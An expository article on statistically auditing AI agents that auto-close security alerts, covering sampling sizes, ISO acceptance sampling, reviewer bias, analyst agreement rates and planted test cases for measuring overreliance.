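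4. A second reviewer confirms any apparent mistake, and the team grades it by the harm it could do.
5. The team reopens any missed attacks, looks for other alerts that the AI closed for the same reason, and decides how many to check next week.

The alerts in a batch should be comparable. The usual reference is *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the third edition of the standard ISO 2859-1. It applies to a continuing series of items from one producer and one process, and it requires inspectors to treat each process separately. If a vendor replaces the language model behind its agent, the SOC arguably has a new process, and earlier checks are weak evidence about the new model's verdicts.

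A team can estimate the AI's error rate only from randomly drawn alerts. *AI Decision Review Guidelines*, a set of proposed procedures for SOCs, combines daily random spot checks with weekly reviews of particular alert types and a full review after each incident. The targeted reviews are good for finding problems, but a team that adds the errors they find to those from the random checks will overestimate how often the AI is wrong.

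Grading matters because the lesser errors are common enough to measure. Tests by Tsegai and colleagues showed agents dismissing attack alerts after searches that returned nothing. If 5% of a week's closures rested on an empty search, a sample of 450 would contain about 22 of them, and the team could estimate the true share at between 3% and 7%. The team would then know how often the AI takes a shortcut that lets attacks through, even if the sample contained no attack.

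### Why the checker should not see the verdict

Survey statisticians call a check "dependent verification" when the checker can see the original answer. In *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012) found that people who checked the coding of survey answers this way missed at least half of the errors. If SOC reviewers missed the same share, the audit would report at most half of the AI's true miss rate. Lyberg and colleagues note that independent verification finds more errors but costs more, and that independent checkers also make mistakes.

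An experiment with language models shows how much a system's measured accuracy can rise when reviewers see its answers first. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had groups of five crowdworkers tag excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines, then graded GPT-4 against the majority's tags. The model scored 0.47 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, when the crowdworkers worked unaided, and 0.79 when they had seen its suggested tags. GPT-4's tags were the same both times, so the difference came from the answer key. Seeing the suggestions didn't make people faster. Tagging conversations is more subjective than judging alerts, and Schroeder and colleagues note that experts might defer less than crowdworkers.

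Knowing an earlier decision can influence experts too. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* cites a study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues in which a second radiologist read each mammogram either with or without knowing the first one's decision. Screening caught 83.1% of cancers when the second reader didn't know the first decision and 75.5% when they did. Reading without that knowledge also produced more false positives, at 2.6% of women compared with 2.2%.

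The audit form can also push reviewers towards agreement. Under *AI Decision Review Guidelines*, reviewers see the AI's decision and mark it correct or incorrect. If they mark it incorrect, they must record the right outcome, the reason, their confidence and the context the AI lacked. If they mark it correct, everything else is optional. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the annotation experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that people accept more of an AI's errors when correcting them takes extra work. A SOC can avoid the problem by asking for the same amount of writing whether the reviewer agrees or not.

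If a queue contains only auto-closed alerts, analysts can infer the AI's verdict on each one even when it isn't shown. A Polish audit of cervical smears, reported in *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, solved a similar problem by adding 1,226 randomly selected slides to 613 that laboratories had probably misread as normal, so that the experts could not tell which ones were under suspicion. A SOC could do this with less extra work by mixing the 450 sampled alerts with the 1,000 that the AI flagged as malicious, which analysts have to review anyway. It would have to hide the AI's verdict on every alert in that queue until the analyst had judged it.

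The Polish researchers also got only 431 of the 613 slides, because some laboratories refused or were unable to hand over the rest. Similarly, a SOC can re-examine an alert only while it still has the logs.

Independent reviewers raise false alarms, so the audit needs a second reviewer to confirm what the first one flags. A random sample of 450 of the 9,000 closed alerts contains an average of 0.5 missed attacks. A reviewer who wrongly calls 1% of harmless alerts malicious would add about 4.5 false ones on average, so without confirmation the audit would report about ten times the true miss rate.

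### What security companies do

The oldest scheme that companies have described checks the work of human analysts. Expel runs a SOC for other organisations, and *How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021) describes how it inspects its analysts' decisions every day. On a typical day analysts handle about 500 alerts, and a program picks 20 at random from the day and night shifts. It also picks five of about 30 investigations and includes every incident, usually two or three. An inspector works through a check sheet for each type of work, fixes and records any defects, and fails the day's batch if there are too many.

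*Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC* (Tevet, 2025) describes a simpler scheme for checking AI verdicts. Intezer's analysts evaluate a random 5% of all alerts its system processes, and customers can also give each verdict a thumbs up or down. Customers choose which verdicts to rate, so their ratings are not a random sample.

The most detailed scheme for AI work comes from the Swiss security company InfoGuard. Bortoluzzi (2026), in *AI Analyses in the SOC*, explains that its application sorts cases by sensor type and criticality and sets a quota for each group, which is much higher for critical cases. It picks the cases at random every week, and reviewers follow a mandatory checklist. Class A errors, such as overlooking a serious incident, can cause real harm. Class B covers serious flaws without immediate security consequences, such as an incomprehensible justification, and Class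 C covers procedural slips. A case gets the grade of its worst error. Reviewers check larger samples and tolerate fewer errors if batches often fail, and check less if quality stays high.

Two other vendors borrow from ISO 2859-1. Wirespeed samples its automated verdicts, as MalcomVetter describes in *Introducing AQL (Acceptable Quality Limits) for Cybersecurity*, and Dropzone AI samples its agent's investigations.

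| Company | Work sampled | Sample | Results in the company's article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expel | Analysts' decisions | 20 of about 500 alerts a day | A chart of passes and failures |
| Intezer | AI verdicts | 5% of all alerts | An escalation rate (3.81%), but no error rate |
| InfoGuard | AI-assisted analyses | Weekly quotas by sensor and criticality | None |
| Wirespeed | Automated verdicts | From the ISO tables | None |
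| Dropzone AI | AI investigations | Based on the ISO standard, size not given | None |

None of these articles gives a rate of missed attacks or compares a period with audits to one without. Expel says its audit programme led it to automate some error-prone work, and that both quality and volume then rose. That may well be true, but Expel gives no measurements that separate the effect of the audits from that of the automation. The articles show that a busy SOC can run audits, but they are not evidence that audits make it safer.

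Tevet reports a margin of error below 2% at 95% confidence for Intezer's checks. If 95% of verdicts are correct, 500 checks are enough to estimate accuracy to within about 2 percentage points. But in the example, only 0.11% of the AI's benign verdicts are missed attacks, so that margin is about 18 times the rate the SOC most needs to know.

Dropzone AI tracks recall, the share of attacks that its agent correctly escalates. This is the right thing to measure, but estimates from small samples vary widely. The AI in the example has a true recall of 90%. With 450 checks, the estimate would be 100% in most weeks, because the sample would contain no missed attack. If the sample contained one, it would count as 20 missed attacks in the whole batch, and the estimate would drop to 82%. Dropzone AI uses rolling averages to smooth out such jumps. The long-term average would also smooth out a real burst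 of misses caused by an attacker's new disguise, so the shorter averages that the company tracks matter more for security.

### Twenty alerts out of five hundred

ISO 2859-1 is a system of acceptance sampling, in which an inspector checks part of a batch and then accepts or rejects all of it. Its tables set the sample size by batch size and inspection level. In the copy published by QCADVISOR (2023), a batch of 281 to 500 items needs 20 checks at Level I, 50 at Level II and 80 at Level III.

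The inspector also needs an acceptance quality limit (AQL), which ISO defines as the highest acceptable average percentage of defective items. For a sample of 20 and an AQL of 4%, the inspector accepts the batch only if two or fewer sampled items are defective. MalcomVetter reads the table the same way.

Peters and Hencinski use the sample of 20 but describe the limit as "no more than four defects", which seems to confuse 4% with four. They list the same limit for a sample of three incidents, and three incidents can't include more than four defective ones. Perhaps Expel's software applies the correct numbers and only the article is wrong. The difference is large:

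| Share of alerts handled wrongly | Batch passes if 2 errors are allowed | Batch passes if 4 errors are allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% | almost always |
| 4% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 68% | 96% |
| 15% | 40% | 83% |
| 25% | 9% | 41% |

The sample should also grow with the batch. In Peters and Hencinski's example, Expel's analysts handled 672 alerts in one day, for which the table gives 32 checks at Level I.

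Even with the correct limit, a daily batch passes two times in five when analysts mishandle 15% of alerts. The standard compensates with switching rules, which move inspectors to stricter or looser checking depending on recent results. Suppose a SOC tightens its checks whenever at least two of the last five daily batches have failed. If the true error rate is 4%, any given set of five days has about a 2% chance of triggering the rule. At 15%, the chance is 91%. Checking 20 alerts a day is therefore enough to reveal a serious problem in ordinary work within a week.

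### Ten missed attacks among nine thousand alerts

Missed attacks are far too rare for samples like that. If a batch of *N* closed alerts contains *m* missed attacks and the reviewers check *n* alerts at random, the chance that they find none is roughly

(1 − n/N)^m.

If a team randomly checks 450 of 9,000 automatically closed alerts, and 10 of the 9,000 are missed attacks, the chance that the checks find none of the 10 is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In most weeks the audit would therefore find no missed attacks, even though the AI was missing a tenth of all attacks.

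A clean sample, meaning one with no misses, puts an upper limit on the miss rate. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of finding no misses in *n* checks is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A clean sample of 450 therefore rules out miss rates above about 0.67% with 95% confidence. But 0.67% of 9,000 alerts is 60 attacks. Since the AI caught 90 attacks in the example, it could have missed 60 of 150, or 40%, and still had a clean audit.

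The table's figures hold for reviewers who recognise every attack they see and take five minutes per alert. The first two sample sizes are the standard's Level I and Level II samples for a batch this large.

| Checks a week | Chance of finding at least one of 10 missed attacks | Missed attacks that a clean sample cannot rule out | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 9% | about 340 | 7 |
| 200 | 20% | 135 | 17 |
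| 450 | 40% | 60 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 69% | 27 | 83 |
| 3,000 | 98% | 9 | 250 |

Lyberg and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers who can see the verdict may recognise only half of the missed attacks in a sample. If so, the numbers in the third column double.

To show that the AI's miss rate is below 0.1%, a SOC needs about 3,000 checks without a single miss, or about 2,550 if the claim covers only that week's 9,000 alerts. The true miss rate has to be much lower than 0.1% for the checks to reliably find no misses. At a true rate of 0.05%, 3,000 checks would find none only 22% of the time.

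Finding one miss leaves nearly as much uncertainty. One missed attack in 450 checks gives an estimate of 20 missed attacks in the whole batch, but the 95% interval runs from 1 to about 110.

A SOC can pool its samples over time, and at 450 a week it would reach 3,000 in seven weeks. This assumes that the AI, the alerts and the attackers stay much the same throughout, which is a lot to assume. Finding missed attacks also takes much longer where attacks are rarer. At the attack rate in the large SOC that Ndichu and colleagues cite, the AI would miss one attack every ten weeks, and an audit of 5% of closed alerts would find one of these misses about every four years.

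An AQL mainly makes sure that good batches pass. A batch that passes can be a good deal worse than the AQL, so passing is not this kind of proof. With an AQL of 0.1%, the tables give a sample of only 125 alerts, and the batch fails if any of them is a missed attack. If 90 of the 9,000 alerts (1%) were missed attacks, the batch would still pass 28% of the time.

Wirespeed treats any missed attack as a critical defect. In MalcomVetter's example, the sample is 20 alerts from a batch of 100, and one missed attack in the sample sends the whole batch back for manual review. A batch with one missed attack still passes 80% of the time. Using small batches instead of one large one makes little difference. If the SOC split the 9,000 alerts into 90 batches of 100, it would make 1,800 checks, reject about two batches and examine nearly 2,000 alerts in total. If it took one Level II sample of 200 from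 the whole week, it would reject the week one time in five and then have to examine all 9,000, which also averages nearly 2,000. Either way, it would find about two of the ten missed attacks on average. Re-examining a rejected batch finds more missed attacks than checking the same number of random alerts only if misses cluster, so it makes more sense to search for alerts that the AI closed for the same reason as the one it got wrong.

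Rules for relaxing the checks are riskier than rules for tightening them. The new edition of ISO 2859-1 allows skip-lot inspection, in which inspectors leave some batches unchecked once a producer has a good record, and InfoGuard's rules include something similar. But an AI that missed ten attacks every week would pass five consecutive weekly checks 64% of the time if each sampled 80 alerts, and about a third of the time if each sampled 200. A good record on samples that small mostly reflects how common formal errors are. A SOC can reasonably check less paperwork after a good month, but it should keep a minimum number of checks for missed attacks regardless of the record. For the same reason, a few clean audits are weak grounds for letting the AI close more kinds of alert.

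### Checking more of the risky alerts

Reviewers will find more missed attacks if they focus their checks on the alerts where misses are more likely. Suppose the SOC can identify 1,000 high-risk alerts among the 9,000, perhaps those that involve administrator accounts or thin evidence, and these contain 8 of the 10 missed attacks. If it uses 300 of its 450 checks on them and the other 150 on the remaining 8,000, the chance of finding at least one missed attack rises from 40% to about 94% in the same 38 hours of work.

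The SOC can no longer read the miss rate straight off the sample, because it has deliberately oversampled the alerts that are most likely to be wrong. It has to weight each miss by the number of alerts that the checked one stands for:

estimated missed attacks = (1,000/300) × misses found in the high-risk group + (8,000/150) × misses found in the rest.

Each miss found in the high-risk group therefore counts as 3.3 missed attacks, and each miss found elsewhere counts as 53. If the checks find two misses in the high-risk group and none elsewhere, the estimate is about 7 missed attacks. A team that forgot the weights and applied the raw rate of 2 in 450 to all automatically closed alerts would report 40.

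Risk-weighted sampling is much better than simple random sampling for finding missed attacks, but only slightly better for estimating how many there are. Because of the weights, a single miss found in the low-risk group adds 53 attacks to the estimate, so the total remains very uncertain. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is about 11 attacks, compared with 14 for a simple random sample.

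It also leaves the SOC less sure about the low-risk alerts. A simple random sample would put about 400 of its checks there, and if all were clean, the team could conclude that it had missed at most about 60 attacks. With 150 clean checks, that limit rises to 160. This is a concern because attackers try to look routine. Intezer's *Alert fatigue is costing you* argues that real attacks often sit among low-severity alerts that nobody examines, including on machines whose security software had marked the threat as dealt with. The risk is real, although the vendor has an interest in saying so because the article promotes a product that investigates every alert.

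If the risk ranking is poor and the high-risk group contains only one of the ten missed attacks, roughly what a random choice of 1,000 alerts would contain, the chance of finding at least one is 41%, no worse than before. If attackers keep all ten out of the group, the chance falls to 17%. A SOC therefore loses little by trying a risk ranking, as long as it keeps a fair number of checks for all other alerts and doesn't use the AI's confidence to choose which alerts count as risky.

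### A quick look at everything

Cervical screening laboratories faced the same choice between checking some slides thoroughly and checking all of them briefly. *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, reports that the recommended method was to re-check, for 60 seconds each, all slides that the first screener had called normal or inadequate. Research had found this at least as good at preventing missed abnormalities as fully re-examining 10% of the normal slides.

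That is plausible because a 10% sample can't catch more than about a tenth of the misses, so a quick look at everything catches more even if it spots only one miss in five. For the SOC in the example, one minute on each of 9,000 alerts would take 150 hours a week, twice as long as five minutes on each of 900. Whether an analyst can spot anything in a minute probably depends on the alert. An abnormal cell is there on the slide for a reviewer to find, but the evidence of an attack may be in a log that nobody has searched.

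An AI could do the quick look instead. The consultancy PwC says that SOCs usually sample about 10% of closed tickets, and it sells an agent that reviews all of them against the SOC's procedures. Reviewing every ticket is a good way to find steps that analysts often skip, especially when the pattern affects only one kind of alert and a small sample could easily miss it. But an analyst can follow the procedure and still miss an attack, and if the reviewing AI has the same blind spots as the one that closed the alert, it will approve the same mistakes. PwC's page gives no error rates. A SOC that used such an agent would still need people to check a random sample of what it had approved.

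### Does an audit change how analysts rely on the AI?

Managers may hope that the audit also makes analysts more careful, but this needs separate evidence from its measurements of the AI's errors. No published trial appears to have tested whether sampling audits change how SOC analysts rely on an AI. For auto-closed alerts, the effect could only be indirect, because no analyst accepted those verdicts. The audit would have to change how analysts treat the verdicts they do see.

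The closest large body of evidence comes from medicine and does not involve AI. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* reviews 292 randomised trials in which health professionals, mostly doctors, learned how their work compared with a standard. The share of cases in which they followed the standard rose by an average of 6.2 percentage points (95% interval 4.1 to 8.2), but the median improvement was only 2.7 points. Feedback worked better when it covered the individual's own work, compared it with that of top performers, involved a respected colleague and included a plan for improvement. Contrary to what the reviewers expected, repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects.

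Most of those trials concerned prescribing and ordering tests, where the doctor can act on a clear recommendation. An analyst can't act as readily on the advice to "reject the AI's verdict when it is wrong". Individual feedback would also need far more data than a SOC has. An analyst who reviewed 100 benign verdicts a day would see about one attack that the AI had missed every nine working days, so a 5% audit would catch at most one of the misses that analyst accepted every nine months. Feedback on more common faults, such as closing alerts without searching the logs, is much more practical.

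Audits might also work by making analysts feel responsible for their decisions, but the evidence on that is mixed. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots using airline-style cockpit automation and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did better, but they may have been more careful people. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, cite another flight-simulation study in which responsibility for accuracy did reduce automation bias. In their own experiment, people chose job applicants with an AI's help, and reminding them of their responsibility did not make them check the AI's advice more thoroughly. Paying people for good performance may not help much either, since bonuses had no consistent effect on how well people caught the AI's errors in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

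Kupfer and colleagues found that people checked more when they were told the system could make mistakes. People who checked more also chose better applicants, though this is only a correlation. This is the most promising result for audits, because an audit produces a list of the AI's confirmed mistakes. Kupfer and colleagues also cite studies in which people who had experienced a system's errors during training relied on it less afterwards. A SOC could build training cases from the attacks its own AI missed. It would also have to track the underreliance rate, since analysts who have just seen ten bad verdicts may start to reject good ones.

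Clean audits could instead lead analysts to trust the AI more. In the example, analysts would hear in most weeks that reviewers had checked 450 closed alerts and found no missed attacks. Any such announcement should also say that the sample could not rule out 60 missed attacks.

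## What does an analyst's rate of agreement with the AI show?

A random audit measures the AI's mistakes, but a SOC manager also wants to know how analysts treat the AI's verdicts. The obvious measure is the agreement rate, the share of alerts on which an analyst's closing decision matches the AI's verdict. The override rate is the share on which they differ. Most SOCs already store both the decisions and the verdicts, so the agreement rate takes almost no effort to calculate. However, a 95% agreement rate could reflect healthy trust or rubber-stamping, and a manager can't tell which from the rate alone.

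### Two analysts with the same score

Let *a*, *O* and *U* again be the AI's accuracy, the overreliance rate and the underreliance rate. Leaving out uncertain verdicts,

agreement rate = a × (1 − U) + (1 − a) × O.

An analyst's rate of agreement with the AI combines agreement with correct verdicts, which a SOC wants, and agreement with wrong ones, which it doesn't. Suppose the AI is 95% accurate and two analysts each review 1,000 of its verdicts. The careful analyst accepts 98% of the correct verdicts and 40% of the wrong ones. The careless analyst accepts 95.4% of the correct verdicts and 90% of the wrong ones.

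| | Careful analyst | Careless analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts accepted (of 950) | 931 | 906 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted (of 50) | 20 | 45 |
| Agreement rate | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| Overrides | 49 | 49 |
| Overrides that were justified | 30 | 5 |

The careful analyst's overreliance and underreliance rates add up to 42, and the careless analyst's add up to about 95, close to the 100 that blind acceptance produces. Their agreement rates are still the same, because wrong verdicts are so rare that a small difference in how often the analysts accept correct verdicts offsets a large difference in how often they accept wrong ones.

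With this AI, an agreement rate of 95.1% is compatible with any overreliance rate from 2% to 100%. Agreement becomes informative only when it is well above the AI's accuracy. An analyst who agrees with the same AI 99% of the time must be accepting at least 80% of its wrong verdicts, because the AI gives five wrong verdicts in every 100 and the analyst rejects only one verdict in 100. But a SOC can draw that conclusion only if it knows the AI's accuracy, which requires independent answers, for example from random audits.

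A manager can learn more by having someone check the overrides. In the table, 61% of the careful analyst's overrides were justified, compared with only 10% of the careless analyst's. This takes 49 checks per analyst instead of 1,000, and it works if both analysts get a similar mix of alerts. But it works badly for benign verdicts, because missed attacks are so rare that nearly all of any analyst's overrides will be false alarms.

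Some agreement also has nothing to do with reliance. If an AI called a random 10% of alerts malicious, and an analyst who never saw its verdicts called a random 5% malicious, they would agree on 86% of alerts because both usually answer "benign". Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this chance agreement, but it doesn't detect overreliance, since an analyst who copies every verdict gets a perfect kappa of 1.

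Researchers who study reliance mostly consider the rate of agreement an incomplete measure of it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* calls the acceptance of advice only an approximation of reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, and included 22 papers from 729 search results.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses the narrower rate, based on cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. For experiments that collected no first answer, it estimates acceptance by comparing people who saw the advice with a group that worked on the same cases without it. A SOC that doesn't want a judge-first workflow could do something similar by giving a few alerts to two analysts and hiding the AI's verdict from one.

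### A university SOC with three agreement rates

The best public record of agreement in a working SOC comes from *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, the study of an AI companion in a university SOC. The researchers compared the companion's draft report with the analyst's final report on 108 tickets (the SOC's records of alerts) from spring and summer 2026. Three of the six analysts handled 100 of the tickets.

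The researchers measured agreement in three ways. Analysts reused at least some of the AI's text on 91% of tickets, kept its verdict on 67% and kept its recommended action on 69%. So an analyst who reuses the AI's text hasn't necessarily accepted its judgement. On 34 tickets, analysts deleted the recommended action and filed the report without one, often leaving the rest nearly unchanged.

The published counts imply this breakdown of verdicts:

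| AI's draft verdict | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

The 67% agreement rate depends heavily on how uncertain verdicts are counted. Here, the 12 tickets that both sides left uncertain count as agreement, and the 28 that the analyst settled count as disagreement. Leaving out all 40 gives 60 matches in 68 tickets, or 88%. Two SOCs could easily report rates this different for identical behaviour.

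Analysts raised the AI's verdict only twice, both times from uncertain to malicious, and accepted all 38 benign verdicts. Their agreement doesn't show whether any of the 38 was a missed attack, though all were probably correct if attacks are as rare there as in most SOCs.

In all seven outright conflicts, the AI called the alert malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. The AI was clearly wrong in only one, where the alert's background notes linked to a known piece of malware as an example and the AI wrote as if that malware was on the university's machine. The researchers regarded the other six as judgement calls. In four of them, the firewall had already blocked the suspicious traffic, and the analyst saw no reason to investigate further. If people who worked in the SOC can't say which side was right, nobody can sort these overrides into good and bad ones.

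Local knowledge makes this even harder. Analysts closed 26 of the uncertain verdicts as benign, and 15 of those came from one detection rule, which fires when a machine uses a free Cloudflare service that makes it reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students use this service all the time, but the alert warns that attackers also use it to control infected machines. An analyst who closes all such alerts from habit would leave nearly the same record as one who checks each machine first.

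The researchers write that their observations seem to ease the worry that analysts trust AI too much, and they have some grounds for this. The logs contained one case in which the AI had invented a web address, and the analyst caught it by asking where the address came from. Analysts also refused to rely on the AI's text until it came with screenshots of the underlying sources.

The study can't show whether analysts relied too much on the AI. Analysts chose which tickets to give it, so they may have picked the ones they expected it to handle well. That selection also changed over time, as the share of tickets handled with the AI rose from about 1% in the first four weeks to 48% in the last four. Nobody judged the tickets independently, either. The researchers acknowledge that the analysts had seen the AI's reasoning and were not independent evaluators of its accuracy, and they suggest hiring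 outside analysts to redo some tickets. Redoing even a few dozen with the AI's report hidden would have provided better evidence about overreliance than the three agreement rates do.

### Elastic's 92%

In its own SOC, Elastic measures how often the AI's verdict matches the analyst's closing reason and calls this AI verdict correctness. The score rose from 60% to 92% after the company gave its AI agents the investigation guide for each detection rule, personnel data such as whether an employee is about to leave, and the closing reasons from the past 30 days of cases on the same rule.

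The two figures probably don't measure the same thing. When the score was around 60%, the AI attached long summaries that analysts had stopped reading, so their closing decisions were close to independent judgements. By the time the score reached 92%, analysts were reading the summaries and could close a case from the team's chat with a button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct". Some of the increase could therefore come from analysts accepting more of the AI's wrong verdicts.

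It is unlikely to explain the whole increase. If the AI had stayed at 60% accuracy, analysts would have to accept at least 80% of its wrong verdicts to produce a score of 92%. But quite different combinations fit, treating each verdict as simply right or wrong:

| AI's true accuracy | Correct verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | "Correctness" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 96% | 30% | 92% |
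| 80% | 98% | 68% | 92% |

The closing reasons create another problem, because they are used both as input to the AI and to grade its answers. Elastic describes a rule that fired 50 times, with 48 false positives. An AI that always answered "benign" would score 96% on that rule and miss the two alerts that weren't false positives. Learning to predict what analysts will write is mostly useful, but it isn't the same as learning to recognise attacks.

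Suppose an attacker installs a remote-support program on an accountant's laptop, and the company's own IT staff use the same program. One wrongly accepted verdict could then spread as follows:

1. A detection rule fires, and the AI calls the alert benign.
2. The analyst reads the short summary and clicks the button, which assigns the case to the analyst, fills in the closure notes, tags the case and closes it.
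3. The dashboard finds that the AI's verdict matches the closing reason and counts it as correct.
4. A week later the attacker does the same thing on another laptop, and the rule fires again. The system retrieves the closed case and gives it to an agent that looks for patterns. That agent takes the closing reason as the truth and links any earlier case with the same activity.
5. The investigating agent receives this pattern along with the new alert. If it also answers "benign", the analyst now sees a verdict backed by a precedent, and has more reason to click.

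After the second click there are two precedents. The first expires after 30 days, but each new closure adds another that lasts 30 days, so the mistake can last as long as the activity keeps recurring. Elastic doesn't report that this has happened. The investigating agent runs its own searches and has to state whether the alert fits or contradicts the pattern, so it may well stop the mistake from repeating. Still, neither the dashboard nor the optional field for reporting AI errors would reveal the mistake, because both depend on an analyst noticing it.

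There are still good reasons for the design. The earlier summaries were wrong about 40% of the time, and reading one took longer than handling the alert by hand, so Elastic was paying for AI that helped nobody. The case history gives the AI information about what is normal in that organisation, which the university's AI lacked. Most closing decisions are presumably right, so most precedents are too. In one of Elastic's examples, the pattern-finding agent used past cases to spot that the AI had been overrating a certain kind of alert.

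Elastic could keep most of these benefits and avoid much of the risk by recording how each case was closed. A one-click closure would count as unchecked. Only cases that someone confirmed in another way, such as by phoning the employee or in a blind audit, would count as truth in the agents' instructions and the accuracy score. The score would then rest on far fewer cases and would probably be lower.

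### Watching agreement over time

A change in the agreement rate may be more useful than its level, because agreement should rise if analysts slowly stop checking the AI's output. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues tracked agreement over time in radiology at two British hospital trusts (*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, 2026). Eight readers, four at each trust, reviewed old chest X-rays with the output of one of two commercial AI products. Each reader judged 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months, and either accepted or rejected everything the AI had reported on an image.

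At the first trust, agreement showed no trend. At the second, it rose significantly (p = 0.020), and the fitted model implies an increase from about 70% to a little over 80%. The abstract says this suggests evolving automation bias, but the full paper states that, without the right answers, the study can't distinguish automation bias from readers correctly learning that the AI was good.

The readers' circumstances fit both explanations. Those at the second trust were junior doctors who fitted the sessions around clinical work and on-call duties, while those at the first were mostly experienced radiographers with time set aside. The junior doctors may have grown tired and started clicking "accept", or they may have had more to learn about the AI because they were less experienced. Luis and colleagues didn't sort the X-rays by difficulty, so easier cases in later sessions could also have contributed.

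The trend also varied between readers. One reader at the second trust agreed more and more with the AI and another less and less, but no reader crossed the control limits that Luis and colleagues had set to separate a real shift from random variation. That is weak reassurance, because the study was small. They chose 18 X-rays per session to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized change. A rough calculation from the published standard error suggests that a test on one reader alone would reliably detect a rise in agreement from 70% only if it reached more than 90% over the ten sessions.

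A SOC has much more data. An analyst who reviews 500 verdicts a week and agrees with 95% of them has a weekly agreement rate that is accurate to about 2 points, so a SOC could spot quite small changes. It would still have to find out what they mean. Agreement also rises when the AI improves or when a flood of easy alerts arrives. Luis and colleagues recommend treating a trend as a signal for further investigation, which seems right. (Some of them work for Newton's Tree, the company behind the monitoring platform.)

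A high override rate is just as ambiguous, because it may reflect careful checking or, as in the simulated SOC study by Malamas and Koutras, lasting distrust after early AI errors. The paper gives neither numerical override rates nor the number of participants, and its charts show only the direction of the effect.

### Planting verdicts that are known to be wrong

The missing ingredient in all these examples is a set of alerts for which the SOC knows the right answer and the analyst doesn't. A SOC can create one with planted cases, test alerts that it puts into the ordinary queue. To measure overreliance, the AI's verdict on the planted case has to be wrong, and there are two ways to make it so:

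- For a wrong benign verdict, the team takes an attack and shows the analyst a benign verdict with a plausible explanation. The share that analysts accept is the overreliance rate on benign verdicts.
- For a wrong malicious verdict, the team takes a harmless alert and shows a malicious verdict. Accepting it costs time and perhaps an unnecessary shutdown, but lets no attacker in.

The Microsoft phishing trial created its AI errors in much the same way. As with ordinary alerts, the scores for benign and malicious verdicts have to stay separate.

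Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, provide some theory for this. They design tests for jobs in which candidates may use AI, and their main worry is a candidate who simply hands in the AI's answer. For each test question they estimate an "AI floor" *c*, the success rate of that strategy. The floor multiplies the information that a question gives about the person by

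1 − c/P,

where *P* is the person's chance of success. If the AI's verdict on an alert is right, an analyst who copies it always succeeds. Then *c* and *P* are both 1, and the alert gives no information about the analyst's ability to catch errors. If the verdict is wrong, copying always fails, *c* is 0, and nothing is lost. So a handful of planted errors can reveal more about this ability than thousands of ordinary alerts.

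Wrong verdicts alone aren't enough, however, because an analyst who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Peh and colleagues model checking tasks with signal detection theory, which compares how often people respond to a real signal with how often they respond to nothing. For an analyst, the usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(share of wrong verdicts rejected) − z(share of correct verdicts rejected),

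where z turns a share into a position on the normal curve. The careful analyst from the first table has a d′ of 2.3 and the careless one 0.4. Anyone who rejects verdicts at random gets 0, whatever the rejection rate. The second share can come from ordinary alerts, as long as someone has confirmed the right answer for a sample of them.

The number of planted cases limits what a SOC can conclude. If an analyst accepts about half of 20 wrong benign verdicts, the margin of error is about 20 points either way. Twenty cases are enough to distinguish an analyst who accepts 40% from one who accepts 90%, but reliably distinguishing 40% from 60% takes about 95 cases per analyst. An analyst who accepts none of the 20 could still have a true overreliance rate of up to 14%.

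Pooling analysts' results gives a more accurate estimate. Ten analysts with 20 cases each give a team average accurate to about 7 points, provided the cases differ. If all ten get the same few attacks, the average mostly reflects how obvious those attacks were. Peh and colleagues cite earlier research on performance tests in which people's scores depended heavily on which tasks they happened to get.

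### What airports have learned from planted threats

Airports have used planted cases for decades. In threat image projection (TIP), the X-ray machine inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices it. A screener who presses the alarm button learns immediately whether the threat was planted. TIP shows how planted cases work as a measuring tool, but it provides no evidence about overreliance because the screener isn't checking an AI's verdict.

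In the largest analysis, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) examined 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They calculated reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. They treat 0.7 as the minimum for a first indication or for comparing groups, and strongly advise at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the person.

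| Reliability | Planted images per screener (average) |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 481 |

Buser and colleagues found that the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability grows with test length, fitted their data well. Applied to these averages, it gives a reliability of only about 0.3 for 20 planted cases. Reliability would be higher if SOC analysts differ from one another more than trained screeners do, which they may. But a ranking of analysts based on 20 cases would probably reflect mostly luck.

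TIP scores did predict performance in the airport's covert tests, in which people tried to carry actual prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose TIP scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found only 79% of the items in these tests, less than their TIP scores suggested. TIP can therefore help compare screeners or track them over time, but a 90% score doesn't mean that a screener would catch 90% of real threats.

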